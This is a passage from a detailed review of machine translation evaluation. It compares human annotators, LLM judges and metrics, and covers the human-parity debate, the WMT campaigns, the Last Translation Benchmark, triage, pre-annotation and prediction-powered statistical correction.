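Defenders of a single score can reply that groups disagree mainly about trifles. Popov and colleagues provide some support. The table shows the share of errors in the gold annotation that each annotator also marked (in %):

| Annotator | All errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Third linguist | 46.8 | 65.3 |
| Assessor, two translations in view | 39.3 | 55.7 |
| Assessor, one translation in view | 31.8 | 49.8 |
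| WMT annotator | 12.3 | 26.6 |

Every annotator found a larger share of the severe errors than of errors overall, but the linguist still found only two thirds of them and the WMT annotator just over a quarter. Annotators got credit for marking the right place even if they called the error minor, so agreement on what is severe must be lower than these figures. Much of the gap between the linguist and the WMT annotator is probably due to haste, since WMT's annotators worked far faster than the linguists.

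Freitag and colleagues found that counting only major errors ranked the systems almost exactly as the full MQM score did. So when systems make many serious mistakes, the weight given to minor errors hardly affects the ranking. That weight matters more as translations improve. In the English to German data, minor errors made up 44% of the penalty for the worst machine system, 56% for the best one and 72% for the best human translation. Disagreements about strong systems are therefore increasingly about minor errors, on which raters agree least.

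How serious an error is also depends on what the translation is for. A closing time an hour off is a serious error on a pharmacy door, but it may hardly matter in a novel where a character walks past the shop. Two groups can agree that the time is wrong and still have good reasons to deduct different amounts.

### Stating the standard in the prompt

An LLM judge, unlike COMET, can receive the translation brief. Merx and colleagues tested this with instructions about audience and intent. One instruction asks for a casual, sarcastic French message between two female friends that says "I am glad that you agree". Without it, the translation model wrote *Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord*, which uses the formal "you" and leaves the speaker's gender open. With it, the model wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*. A strict annotator might mark *finalement* ("in the end") as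 an addition, but the word helps convey the sarcasm.

The researchers always showed their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, the instruction but didn't tell it whether the translation model had seen it. Giving the instruction to a translation model with 12 billion parameters raised its average score for suiting the audience from 74.2 to 85.4, but xCOMET-XL and chrF++ gave lower scores to translations made with instructions in all five languages. For 21% to 50% of all sentences in conversations and social media texts, depending on the language and type of text, the judge scored the instructed version higher while xCOMET-XL scored the uninstructed one higher. The human references were rather formal, which may have lowered both metrics' scores for casual translations.

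In this study, the native speakers' scores for meaning and for suiting the audience correlated at 0.86. The two scores differed by more than 20 points for 12% of all translations and for 21.4% of those from conversations. A single score would have lost little information for most texts, but a company that translates chat messages has much more reason to ask for both.

Someone still has to interpret a brief. Only one native speaker per language checked the judge, so "casual" in Khmer meant whatever that person considered casual. Gemini 3 Flash drafted the instructions and a person revised them, so they may have been unusually easy for the same model to follow.

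WMT has now brought specifications back into its main translation task. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026), the announcement of the 2026 campaign, allows systems to disregard the added instructions but counts failure to follow them as a translation error. The instructions cover formality, glossaries, file formats and stylistic features such as slang or stretched words ("yuhuuuuuu"). They can even contradict the source. In an example from WMT (2026), the system has to translate a post written in slang into formal language. A translator who preserved the slang would satisfy most ideas of equivalence but still make an error under this rule.

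Participants have adapted their judges to the task's instructions. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a judge that compares two candidate translations. Unless the task's instruction only names the two languages, the prompt includes it and has the judge assess how faithfully each candidate follows it. This makes the standard explicit, but it doesn't determine which candidate the judge should prefer if the more accurate one has the wrong tone. For that, the instruction would also have to state priorities or weights.

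Dialects present a similar problem, because naming a variety doesn't fully define it. WMT's 2026 targets include Traditional Chinese for Taiwan, where "software" is 軟體. Converting the mainland word character by character gives 軟件, which uses the right script and is normal in Hong Kong but sounds foreign in Taiwan. For Ladin, a minority language of the Italian Alps with several local varieties, WMT's partners include a Ladin language institute. Its idea of correct Ladin may differ from that of a speaker from another valley, and a developer who doesn't speak Ladin couldn't tell which of the two a judge had learned.

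The argument therefore counts against scores published without the brief, the weights and a description of the raters, but it doesn't rule out LLM judges. With that information, a buyer can at least see which standard the score reflects. If the report also gives separate scores for accuracy and tone, the law firm and the advertising agency can each apply their own weights.

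## Can a judge assess translations that match or exceed professional work?

A clear error, such as a wrong closing time, is easy to penalise under almost any standard. A translation is harder to judge when it has no such error and may be as good as a professional's. Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether machines have reached that level, and their answers have depended heavily on how they tested it.

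### The parity claim of 2018

In 2018, Microsoft researchers led by Hany Hassan announced that their system had achieved human parity in translating Chinese news into English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the machine and human translations. Their raters were bilingual crowd workers who scored one sentence at a time.

Two groups soon repeated the comparison under stricter conditions. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk had professional translators compare the two versions, both as isolated sentences and as whole documents. When judging accuracy, the translators had no clear preference between isolated sentences but preferred the human translation of whole documents. Some mistakes, such as giving one company two different names, are visible only across several sentences. Antonio Toral and colleagues, in *Attaining the Unattainable?*,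 pointed out that half of the Chinese source sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, which makes it easier to translate again. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were clearly better.

WMT's campaigns now meet most of these objections by using original source texts, document context and mostly professional annotators. Another weakness of Hassan's definition is that a study with fewer ratings is more likely to find parity. Suppose human translations are truly 2 points better on a 100-point scale and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20. With 200 ratings for each side, only about 17% of studies would find a significant difference, and the rest would report parity. With 2,000 ratings for each side, 89% would find the difference.

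### Human translations at WMT

WMT's annotators rate the human reference alongside the machine translations without being told which is which. WMT then sorts all entries into clusters separated by statistically significant differences. In 2024 the human reference was in the top cluster for 7 of 11 language pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In 2025 it was in the top cluster for only 6 of 15 (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). In the other nine, annotators rated at least one machine system significantly higher than the professional translation.

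The organisers also had LLM judges score the references. In 2024 the judge was GPT-4 with GEMBA-MQM, so the scores are penalties. The 2025 scores are the average of GPT-4.1 and Command A with GEMBA-ESA. Six language pairs from English appear in both years' results:

| English to | Judge's score, 2024 | Human cluster, 2024 | Judges' score, 2025 | Human cluster, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | −2.03 | 1 | 79.7 | 3 |
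| Icelandic | −1.68 | 1 | 72.9 | 1 |
| Japanese | −1.68 | 1 | 81.0 | 1 |
| Russian | −2.55 | 1 | 69.7 | 3 |
| Ukrainian | −1.78 | 3 | 84.0 | 2 |
| Chinese | −2.45 | 2 | 74.6 | 2 |

The references for Czech and Russian fell from the first cluster to the third. Better systems are one likely reason, but the texts also changed, and the translators may have changed too, since various agencies supply the references. Tom Kocmi, who leads the campaign, told Slator's podcast that the translators work under fatigue and time pressure and are not allowed to start from machine output. He also called claims of human parity unreliable. A system that beats the reference has beaten one agency's work on one set of texts, and that work may be well below what a good translator with enough time could produce.

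The judges' scores were a poor guide to where the annotators placed a reference. In 2025 the six references that annotators placed in the first cluster averaged 78.0 from the judges, and the seven others that the judges scored averaged 77.4. The worst mismatch was the Icelandic reference, which annotators put 20 points above the best machine system but which received the second-lowest judge score of the 13 references. Command A, which its developers had not optimised for Icelandic, rated it 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did.

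Some mismatch between a reference's cluster and its judge score is unavoidable, because only the cluster depends on the competing systems. Comparing reference and system scores within one language is fairer. For English to Czech, the same two judges gave the reference 79.7, while their scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the preliminary ranking average 87.7. The annotators also rated the reference below the best systems. In 2024 a low judge score correctly pointed to a problem with the Hindi reference, although the agency that supplied it had called the translations flawless.

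The 2026 campaign makes such comparisons harder. Its references are edited or automatically selected machine output, according to WMT26, and WMT (2026) planned to use no human reference for many language pairs. The findings paper, subtitled *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, is on Machine Translate's programme for the November conference. Even if an edited reference ranks first in the campaign, that will show only that a translator can improve on a machine's draft.

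### Why small differences are hard to judge

A metric that compares translations with a reference can't give a translation a higher score for being better than the reference. chrF, for example, gives its top score only to a translation that is identical to the reference. If the reference for the pharmacy notice contained the clumsy "by way of exception", a system would lose points for writing natural English instead. For the nine language pairs of 2025 in which some system beat the reference, a similarity score favours systems that imitate the weaker reference.

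Reference-free judges avoid this problem, but strong translations give them few errors to count. Suppose one system makes an average of 0.3 errors per segment and another 0.2, scattered at random. About 61% of segments will then contain no error from either system, so they can't help show which is better. The judge also keeps raising false alarms, so its precision falls. If a judge finds half of all real errors and raises one false alarm in every two segments, its precision is 80% on a weak translation with four errors per segment, but 17% on a strong one with one error in every five segments.

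The differences that remain are often matters of taste. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) give an example from the WMT26 data, in which someone, apparently speaking of a racehorse, says that he was "travelling beautifully". The table shows four Czech versions with their scores for the whole passage:

| Translator | Czech wording | Annotator's score | Metric's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | *krásně cestoval* ("travelled beautifully", as on a journey) | 70 | 86.0 |
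| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *běžel krásně* ("ran beautifully") | 90 | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *běžel nádherně* ("ran wonderfully") | 100 | 83.2 |
| Human | *cválal krásně* ("galloped beautifully") | 90 | 84.4 |

The metric gave its highest score to the only version with a clear mistake. The annotator marked *krásně* in the Gemini and human versions, and each lost 10 points, but another annotator might have marked nothing.

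Noise in the annotators' ratings also hides small gaps between systems. The four main domains of the 2025 test set for translation from English have 332 segments. If the score difference between two systems varies from segment to segment with a standard deviation of 15 points, a test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.3 points. Detecting a true gap of 1 point with the same probability would take nearly 1,800 segments. A judge that disagrees with the annotators about two systems this close may be right, but their ratings can't show whether it is.

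### When the translator knows more than the judge

The most serious difficulty is that a translator may solve a problem the judge hasn't noticed. Zouhar and colleagues give the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol translated "nurses" into Czech as *sestry*, which means female nurses. The human translator noticed that the nurses must be men and wrote *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers. A judge that overlooks "men's" will accept *sestry* as the ordinary word and may mark *zdravotníci* as imprecise.

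This sentence comes from the Last Translation Benchmark, which Zouhar and colleagues released in September 2026 with 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Contributors built each example as follows:

1. The contributor writes or finds a difficult text and provides a correct translation.
2. A website shows up to ten machine translations of it.
3. The contributor writes rules that name the specific failures, such as "the term for 'nurse' must not imply women".
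4. An LLM checks every translation against the rules. The human translation must pass, and all but two of ten machine translations must fail.
5. A second speaker of both languages checks that a competent translator could pass and that the failures matter.

Human translations therefore beat machine translations on this benchmark by design, and the size of their lead doesn't show how well machines handle ordinary texts. The benchmark is more useful for testing judges. Zouhar and colleagues had six models score the translations in a subset of 911 texts, using an ordinary judging prompt that doesn't include the rules. In the table comparing the judges, the second column gives the share of each model's own translations that pass the rules, as checked by Gemma 4. The last column, worked out from the published scores, gives the human translations' rank out of 30 when compared with 29 machine systems.

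| Judge | Own translations that pass (%) | Score for human translations | Score for Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations | Rank of human translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 90.8 | 95.4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 18.2 | 74.4 | 82.5 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 14.7 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 | 12.0 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 8.2 | 73.9 | 81.2 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | 24 |

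All six judges scored Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations higher than the human ones, although most of Gemini's broke at least one rule. The better a model translated these texts, the higher it ranked the human translations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best translator of the six, ranked only its own translations above the human ones. Six models are a small sample, but this pattern would be expected if models miss the same difficulties when judging as when translating.

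Trained metrics did worse. The reference-free version of COMET-22 ranked the human translations last of all 30. Reference-based metrics ranked them first, but only because the human translations were also the references, so the metrics were comparing each one with itself.

Twenty-two annotators checked a sample of 317 examples, and at first they didn't see the rules either. They gave the human translations an average of 81.4 and Gemini's 77.0, so the human lead doesn't depend only on rules the translators wrote themselves. But the lead was modest, given that the texts were chosen because machines fail on them.

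Overlooked difficulties may not fully explain the scores. When Zouhar and colleagues gave LLMs the rules before translation, 89.8% of the translations passed, and the judges scored them at 86.0 on average. The human translations passed about as often or more, but the six judges' scores for them averaged 76.8. Volunteers may have made small slips that the rules don't cover. The judges may also give higher scores to text written the way machines write.

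### Literal and literary translation

Machine and human translations differ in how literal they are. Translationese is wording that follows the source too closely to sound native. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) measures literalness in translations from English into 54 languages, produced by people, two older translation systems and six open LLMs.

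Their index combines six measures. One compares the order of word classes in the source and the translation:

similarity = 2 × longest common subsequence / (words in source + words in translation).

The German sentence *Die Apotheke schließt heute um sechs* consists of an article, noun, verb, adverb, preposition and number. "The pharmacy closes today at six" has the same six word classes in the same order, so its similarity is 12/12 = 1. "We shut at six today" shares only the verb, preposition and number in the same order, so its similarity is 6/11 = 0.55. Another measure counts how often the links between source words and their translations cross. The literal version has no crossings, while the freer one has two because "today" moves behind "at" and "six".

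Marmonier and colleagues found that human translations were significantly less literal than those of every system they tested, though recent LLMs came much closer than older systems. When LLMs revised their own translations several times, each version was less literal than the one before. The size of the difference between human and machine translations is uncertain because the study analysed only translations to which MetricX-24 assigned few errors, and these were less than half of the total. MetricX used an edited version of the human translation as its reference, so it may have excluded free machine translations more often than free human ones.

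The result most relevant to judging comes from Marmonier and colleagues, who tested LLMs as editors of human drafts. Human editors were more likely to revise literal passages, while LLMs tended to leave those alone and revise idiomatic ones, although most of the LLMs' changes still made the text freer. An editor, like a judge, has to decide which passages need correction, so a model with these habits might mark a translator's most natural phrases as errors. However, the study tested editing rather than scoring.

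Such habits should matter most in literary translation. Suppose a novel has the German sentences *Es regnete. Es regnete seit Tagen.* One translator writes "It was raining. It had been raining for days." Another writes "Rain. Days of it." If the narrator is curt and tired, the second version may be much better. An MQM annotator can't reward this, because the protocol only deducts points for errors, and neither version has any. A cautious judge might even deduct points from the second for its missing verbs.

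Ran Zhang, Wei Zhao and Steffen Eger tested this with published literary translations in *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (2024). Student annotators using MQM rated nearly 60% of the published human translations equal to or worse than machine versions. When evaluators instead chose the best and worst of several versions, they picked out the human translation 80% to 100% of the time. Automatic metrics did so at most 20% of the time. The machine versions were also more literal. Marmonier and colleagues confirmed this for newer models, though not specifically for published literature.

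WMT's 2025 results, in which literary texts were the easiest domain and speech the hardest, are weak evidence against this because they show little about whether machines can translate a demanding novel. The English literary source was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction website, and translation agencies rather than literary translators produced the references. Speech was probably hardest because the automatic transcripts contained errors.

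### Harder texts and direct comparison

The organisers of the 2025 campaign tried to widen the gaps between systems by choosing harder texts. They used a model trained to predict, from the source alone, how well systems would translate each paragraph. They kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality, after removing garbled ones by hand. They did this for news, speech and social media, where they had enough material to choose from. For English news they used only opinion pieces, which tend to be more literary than news reports.

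Harder texts give judges more errors to find, but they are hard for people too, and the human references won in a smaller share of language pairs than the year before. A model that predicts difficulty from past ratings may also miss difficulties that past annotators overlooked. The sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" is short and simple, and nothing on its surface suggests that strong systems will fail on it.

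Direct comparison, which the 2026 campaign adopted, reduces noise instead. According to WMT26, the campaign also gradually collected fewer ratings for weaker systems. If 20 systems share 6,000 ratings equally, each gets 300. Giving the weaker ten only 100 each leaves 500 for each of the stronger ten, which reduces the random error in their average scores by 23%. More precise ratings don't help with a problem that every annotator has overlooked, such as the nurses' gender.

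### Questions, reasons and rules

A comprehension test checks whether a reader can answer questions from the translation alone. *AskQE*, for example, generates questions about the source and compares answers based on the source with answers based on the translation. "When does the pharmacy close today?" would expose the error in "half past six", even to someone who knows no German. But "Closing early today: 5.30 p.m." and the clumsy "by way of exception at half past five" would both pass. Such questions can't distinguish between accurate translations or measure the curt tone of "Rain. Days of it." They also depend on someone knowing what to ask. A question about the sport in the nurses' sentence, for instance, wouldn't test the sentence's only difficulty.

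Experts who explain their scores can point out what others have missed. Nobody has tested a full panel of this kind on the WMT rankings, but the annotators of the Last Translation Benchmark did something similar. After their first scores they saw the contributor's rules, with which they were free to disagree, and scored the translations again:

| Translator | Score before seeing the rules | Score after seeing the rules |
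|---|---|---|
| Human | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 63.7 | 52.4 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The human lead over Gemini grew from 4.4 points to 22.7. The drop in the machines' scores suggests that the annotators had overlooked errors or thought them unimportant. The rise in the human score is more surprising, since the text hadn't changed. Some annotators had probably mistaken deliberate choices for errors until they saw the reasons for them. Others may have deferred to the rules, and the design can't separate the two effects. Having reviewers argue for opposing views would be a better test than using a single set of rules.

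Rules also help LLMs, because a model with the rules in its prompt only has to check whether a translation handles the difficulty, without having to notice it first. Annotators scored seven of the entries, which form 21 pairs, and all six models ranked them in the annotators' order except for one pair. Kendall's tau with the annotators was 0.905 for these rule checks, 0.349 for ordinary judging prompts and 0.162 for metrics. The annotators' ranking was the same before and after they saw the rules, so the agreement isn't a result of showing both groups the same hints. Self-preference also shrank for most models. Some checkers are still too strict. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite rejected about one in ten human translations, all of which had passed the original check.

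The experts' lists of required terms in *DiscoX* serve a similar purpose. Using these lists, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a human expert's translations at 80.16 out of 100 and those of GPT-5, the best model, at 76.66. Nearly half of the gap was in appropriateness (style, tone and cultural references), which counts for only 20 of the 100 points. The lists probably favoured the human, because the experts had refined them after studying the mistakes of two LLMs. *DiscoX* reports no margin of error for the difference.

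Both benchmarks depend on people to identify the difficulties. When Zouhar and colleagues had LLMs write their own rules before translating, the share of translations that passed rose from 7.2% to only 12.9%, compared with 89.8% for the contributors' rules. The contributors' rules cover only specific failures, so a translation can pass them and still be poor in other ways. Each rule also applies to only one text, so a company with a new contract to translate has no rules for it until someone who knows both languages has read it and worked out where a translator might go wrong.

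## How should a judge's scores be combined with human work?

Few people can spot difficulties like the nurses' gender, and their time is expensive. A judge can replace these people altogether, or it can choose which translations they read (triage), mark likely errors before they start (pre-annotation) or extend a small set of their ratings to a much larger test (statistical correction).

### Triage: sending people the riskiest translations

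In triage, a judge scores every translation and people check as many of the lowest-scoring ones as the budget allows. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested this on Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Three language models translated 15,493 passages into English. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored a sample of 3,000 translations with a GEMBA-DA prompt and no reference translation, and Metzger averaged their scores.

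The same three models supplied the labels for testing these scores. In a separate run, the models were given a published English translation and labelled each translation as valid or as containing a minor or major error, and the majority label was used. They found major errors in 207 of the 3,000 translations. The 300 translations with the worst scores included 169 of those 207 (81.6%).

Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, also labelled 500 translations by hand. In this smaller set, the 50 worst-scoring translations (10%) contained 43 of the 91 major errors, or only 47.3%. Much of the drop occurred because Metzger had deliberately filled the set with difficult cases. It had so many major errors that even a perfect judge could have placed only 50 of the 91, or 54.9%, in the worst-scoring 10%.

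A fairer measure is the probability that a translation with a major error gets a worse score than one without. This fell from 97.0% with the models' labels to 92.4% with Metzger's. Part of that drop may also come from the difficult cases. Scoring the judges against both sets of labels on the same 500 translations would isolate the effect of the labels.

A catch rate measured against models' labels will probably drop somewhat when measured against human labels. If all three models misunderstand a Buddhist term, they give the translation a good score and then label it valid, so the test never counts the missed error. The published translation makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The models labelled 85 of Metzger's 91 major errors as major, but they also found errors in 102 translations that Metzger considered valid. A catch rate based on models' labels is provisional until qualified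 readers have labelled a random sample of the same translations. Metzger's set wasn't random, and no second reader checked the labels.

Triage also worked best when the judges were stronger than the translation models. With stronger judges, the worst-scoring 10% contained 81.6% of the major errors. That share fell to 61.4% when Metzger used judges of the same class as the translation models, with none scoring its own output. A publisher that already translates with the strongest available model can't use a stronger one as the judge.

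A judge can also pick out translations that people can skip. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark errors in English-to-German translations from 13 systems, one of them human. It marked nothing in 23.8% of segments, and annotators who saw these segments added no errors to 88% of them. Scoring all the unmarked segments 100 without human review would have saved nearly a quarter of the budget and changed the order of only one of the 78 system pairs. That is acceptable for a ranking but riskier for publication, because annotators did mark errors in the other 12% of these segments.

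### Pre-annotation: correcting the judge's marks

In the main experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, professional translators started from GPT-4's marks. They deleted, changed or added marks and then set the ESA score themselves.

| | From scratch | With the judge's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
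| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two annotators' scores | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Correlation with the annotator's own scores two months later | 0.222 | 0.486 |

The time per error fell by more than half, mainly because the judge had already supplied 1.51 marks per segment. The time per segment fell by only 10%. The gain in consistency matters more, since about 2,000 assisted ratings produced as stable a system ranking as 2,500 ratings from scratch. But annotators who see the same marks will tend to agree even when the marks are wrong. The assisted scores also agreed more closely with WMT's separate MQM annotation than the unassisted ESA scores did, which is better evidence of quality.

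Riley and colleagues ran a similar test with professional MQM annotators, using GEMBA-MQM and a fine-tuned Gemini model as judges. The annotators left just under half of the judges' marks unchanged and deleted about a quarter. They also added new marks, equal in number to 174% of the judges' marks for Chinese to English and 202% for English to German. The researchers then compared annotations with a standard set of human annotations that a person had reviewed a second time. Annotations that started from a judge's marks agreed with this standard better than annotations from scratch in nearly every comparison. Starting from a judge's marks also took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German.

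In the first study, which used ESA, the judge marked three times as many errors as unassisted annotators did, while in the second, which used MQM, the annotators marked 2.7 times as many as the judges. Both studies used GPT-4 with a GEMBA prompt on WMT's 2023 data, so much of the difference probably comes from the annotators, who work more thoroughly under MQM than under ESA. Skipping the segments a judge leaves unmarked may therefore miss few of the errors that ESA annotators would find, but many that an MQM specialist would find.

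### Do annotators accept what they are shown?

Suppose a judge marks "close" and "by way of exception" in the pharmacy notice but misses "half past six". An annotator who only reviews the existing marks will also miss the wrong time. The annotator could also make the opposite mistake and leave a false mark in place.

To test whether annotators overlook errors that the judge misses, Zouhar and colleagues replaced part of some translations with nonsense and left it unmarked. Annotators working with the judge's marks highlighted the nonsense in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for those working from scratch. However, they scored the damaged version below the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for those working from scratch. This evidence is mixed, and it may not extend to plausible errors such as a wrong hour, which are harder to notice than nonsense. The annotators made as many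 corrections at the end of the task as at the beginning, which suggests they didn't grow complacent.

Riley and colleagues tested the opposite mistake by adding false major errors at random to words that no annotator had marked. Annotators left 12.8% of these unchanged for Chinese to English and 24.8% for English to German. A few annotators account for much of this. One English to German annotator kept 78.8% of the false errors, against a median of 13.5%. Planting a few false marks in ordinary work would identify such annotators early.

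Popov and colleagues had experts annotate English to Russian translations and then revise their work after reading reports from ORBIT-MC, the three-model judge. The experts' annotations rose from 5.60 to 7.04 per segment, and their average accuracy score fell from 76.6 to 72.3, towards the judge's 60.2. The study didn't measure whether the changes were right. When Riley and colleagues had annotators revise their own work without a judge, annotations increased by about 19% for one language pair and 31% for the other. The increase in Popov and colleagues' study was 26%, so revising alone could explain it.

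A judge's bias towards its own translations can also affect the human ratings. In the experiment with GPT-4's marks, both the assisted annotators and the judge alone ranked GPT-4's translations first. Zouhar and colleagues suggest taking the marks from two different models, much as a mixed panel of judges dilutes self-preference. They also advise against using assisted ratings to test metrics, because they are biased towards the judge that supplied the marks.

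### Statistical correction: a small human sample and a large automatic one

In prediction-powered evaluation, people rate a random sample of segments and the judge scores all of them. The sample shows how far the judge is off, and a formula corrects for it. Gao and colleagues apply this to the difference between two translation systems, X and Y:

estimated lead of X = *λJ*<sub>rest</sub> + (*H* − *λJ*<sub>sample</sub>).

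*H* is X's average lead in the human scores. *J*<sub>sample</sub> is X's average lead in the judge's scores on the same segments, and *J*<sub>rest</sub> is X's average lead in the judge's scores on the segments that no human rated. The weight *λ* sets how much the judge's scores count, and at *λ* = 0 only the human scores count.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 segments, of which people rate 200:

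| Segments | X's lead, human scores | X's lead, judge's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 200 rated by people | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 800 others | – | 3.0 |

On the rated segments, the judge puts X ahead by 4.0 points and the human raters put X ahead by 1.0, so the judge overstates X's lead by 3 points. On the other segments, the judge puts X ahead by only 3.0 points, which suggests that the rated sample happened to favor X. With *λ* = 0.5, the combined estimate of X's lead is 0.5 × 3.0 + (1.0 − 0.5 × 4.0) = 0.5 points, lower than the 1.0 from the human scores alone.

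A constant bias cancels out because it is in both *J*<sub>rest</sub> and *J*<sub>sample</sub>. If the judge gave X 9 more points on every segment, perhaps because X is the same model as the judge, the estimate would still be 0.5.

The best weight is

*λ* = *r* × (*s*<sub>H</sub> / *s*<sub>J</sub>) / (1 + *n*/*N*),

where *r* is the correlation between the human and the judge's score differences, *s*<sub>H</sub> and *s*<sub>J</sub> are their standard deviations, *n* is the number of rated segments and *N* the number of others. If *r* is 0.5 and the standard deviations are 15 and 12, *λ* is 0.5 × 1.25 / 1.25 = 0.5. The three ways of comparing the systems then give:

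| Method | X's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 segments | 3.2 | 2.5 to 3.9 |
| People alone, 200 segments | 1.0 | −1.1 to 3.1 |
| Combined | 0.5 | −1.4 to 2.4 |

X is the clear winner on the judge's scores alone, but the combined estimate doesn't show which system is better. Its interval is slightly narrower than the one from human scores alone, and as narrow as 250 human-rated segments would give. Using the judge therefore saved 50 human ratings out of 250, or 20%.

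As the number of unrated segments grows, the saving approaches *r*², here 25%. The leading judges of 2026 reached a PDP of about 0.74, which would suggest a saving of about half, but the correlation for two similar systems is probably lower because PDP pools all pairs of systems, including very unequal ones.

Gao and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing samples from six WMT datasets. The 95% confidence intervals based on GEMBA alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined GEMBA scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. With small human samples, however, the standard test can report differences that don't exist. They recommend a permutation test, which is more reliable but less likely to detect a real difference.

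The correction makes the result match what the annotators would have said about all the segments, so it doesn't remove their mistakes. The riskiest 10% from triage aren't a random sample, so their ratings can't simply go into the formula. Ratings by people who saw the judge's marks can't either, because they may already contain some of the judge's bias. A team that uses triage or pre-annotation therefore needs a separate random sample, rated by people who don't see the judge's marks.

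### Replacement: the price and the decisions it suits

Popov and colleagues estimated the cost of one pass over 10,000 translations:

| Annotator or judge | Cost |
|---|---|
| Professional expert | $48,920 |
| Assessor without translation training | $6,500 |
| ORBIT-MC (three models, merged) | $1,720 |
| ORBIT-SC with Gemini 3.1 Pro | $385 |
| ORBIT-SC with GPT-5.4 | $85 |

ORBIT-MC costs about a twenty-eighth as much as the expert and about a quarter as much as the assessor. The expert's cost reflects a slow protocol that takes about 21 minutes per translation. If the expert took 68 seconds per translation, as WMT's ESA annotators did, the same hourly pay would come to about $2,600, or one and a half times the cost of ORBIT-MC. In the original ESA study, Kocmi and colleagues measured a median of 29 seconds per paragraph for ESA and 38 for MQM. ORBIT-MC therefore saves a lot of money only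 when the work would otherwise require the expert's thoroughness.

These prices also leave out the cost of checking the judge. At the expert rate, one pass over the 600 translations in Popov and colleagues' test set would cost about $2,900, more than running ORBIT-MC on all 10,000. The judge needs to be checked again for each new language and each new version of the model.

Replacing human work with a judge's scores is easiest to justify while a system is still under development, when a wrong choice between two versions does little harm and people will test the final one. It is also reasonable for finding errors in a language pair where someone has checked the judge. For English to Russian, ORBIT-MC found more of the serious errors than the third expert did. An editor still has to decide what to change, because on average more than half of the judge's marks had no match in the annotation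 of the expert it was compared with. ORBIT-MC can also replace assessors for ranking English to Russian translations, since it matched them at a lower price.

The evidence doesn't support replacing experts when the choice between systems is close. The third expert beat ORBIT-MC at ranking by MQM penalty, and the intervals from GEMBA alone show that a biased judge's scores can look precise. The evidence also doesn't support replacing experts when the judge is related to one of the systems being compared, or in a language where nobody has checked the judge. Neither ORBIT-MC nor a single expert found enough of the errors to work alone on a medicine leaflet, where one serious error can do harm, so the publisher needs both.

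When the choice between two systems is close, statistical correction costs much less than having experts rate every segment. Having an expert rate 200 segments from each system would cost about $2,000 at Popov and colleagues' rate, but in the example above that sample was too small to show which system was better.
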